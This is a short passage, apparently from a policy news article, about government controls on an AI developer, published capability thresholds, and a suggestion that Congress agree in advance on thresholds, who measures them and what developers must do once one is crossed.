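The controls may have been justified, but the government never published what level of capability had led to them. Other developers therefore could not tell what would bring the same treatment, and Anthropic could not fix a stated problem and ask for the controls to end. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, published criteria for their own thresholds, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them and what to do next.

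Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that American AI policy tends to stand still and then change suddenly when something frightens people. If so, Congress may have only a few weeks to pass a law. Members could use those weeks to vote if they had already agreed on a threshold, who would measure it, and what a developer would have to do once it was crossed.
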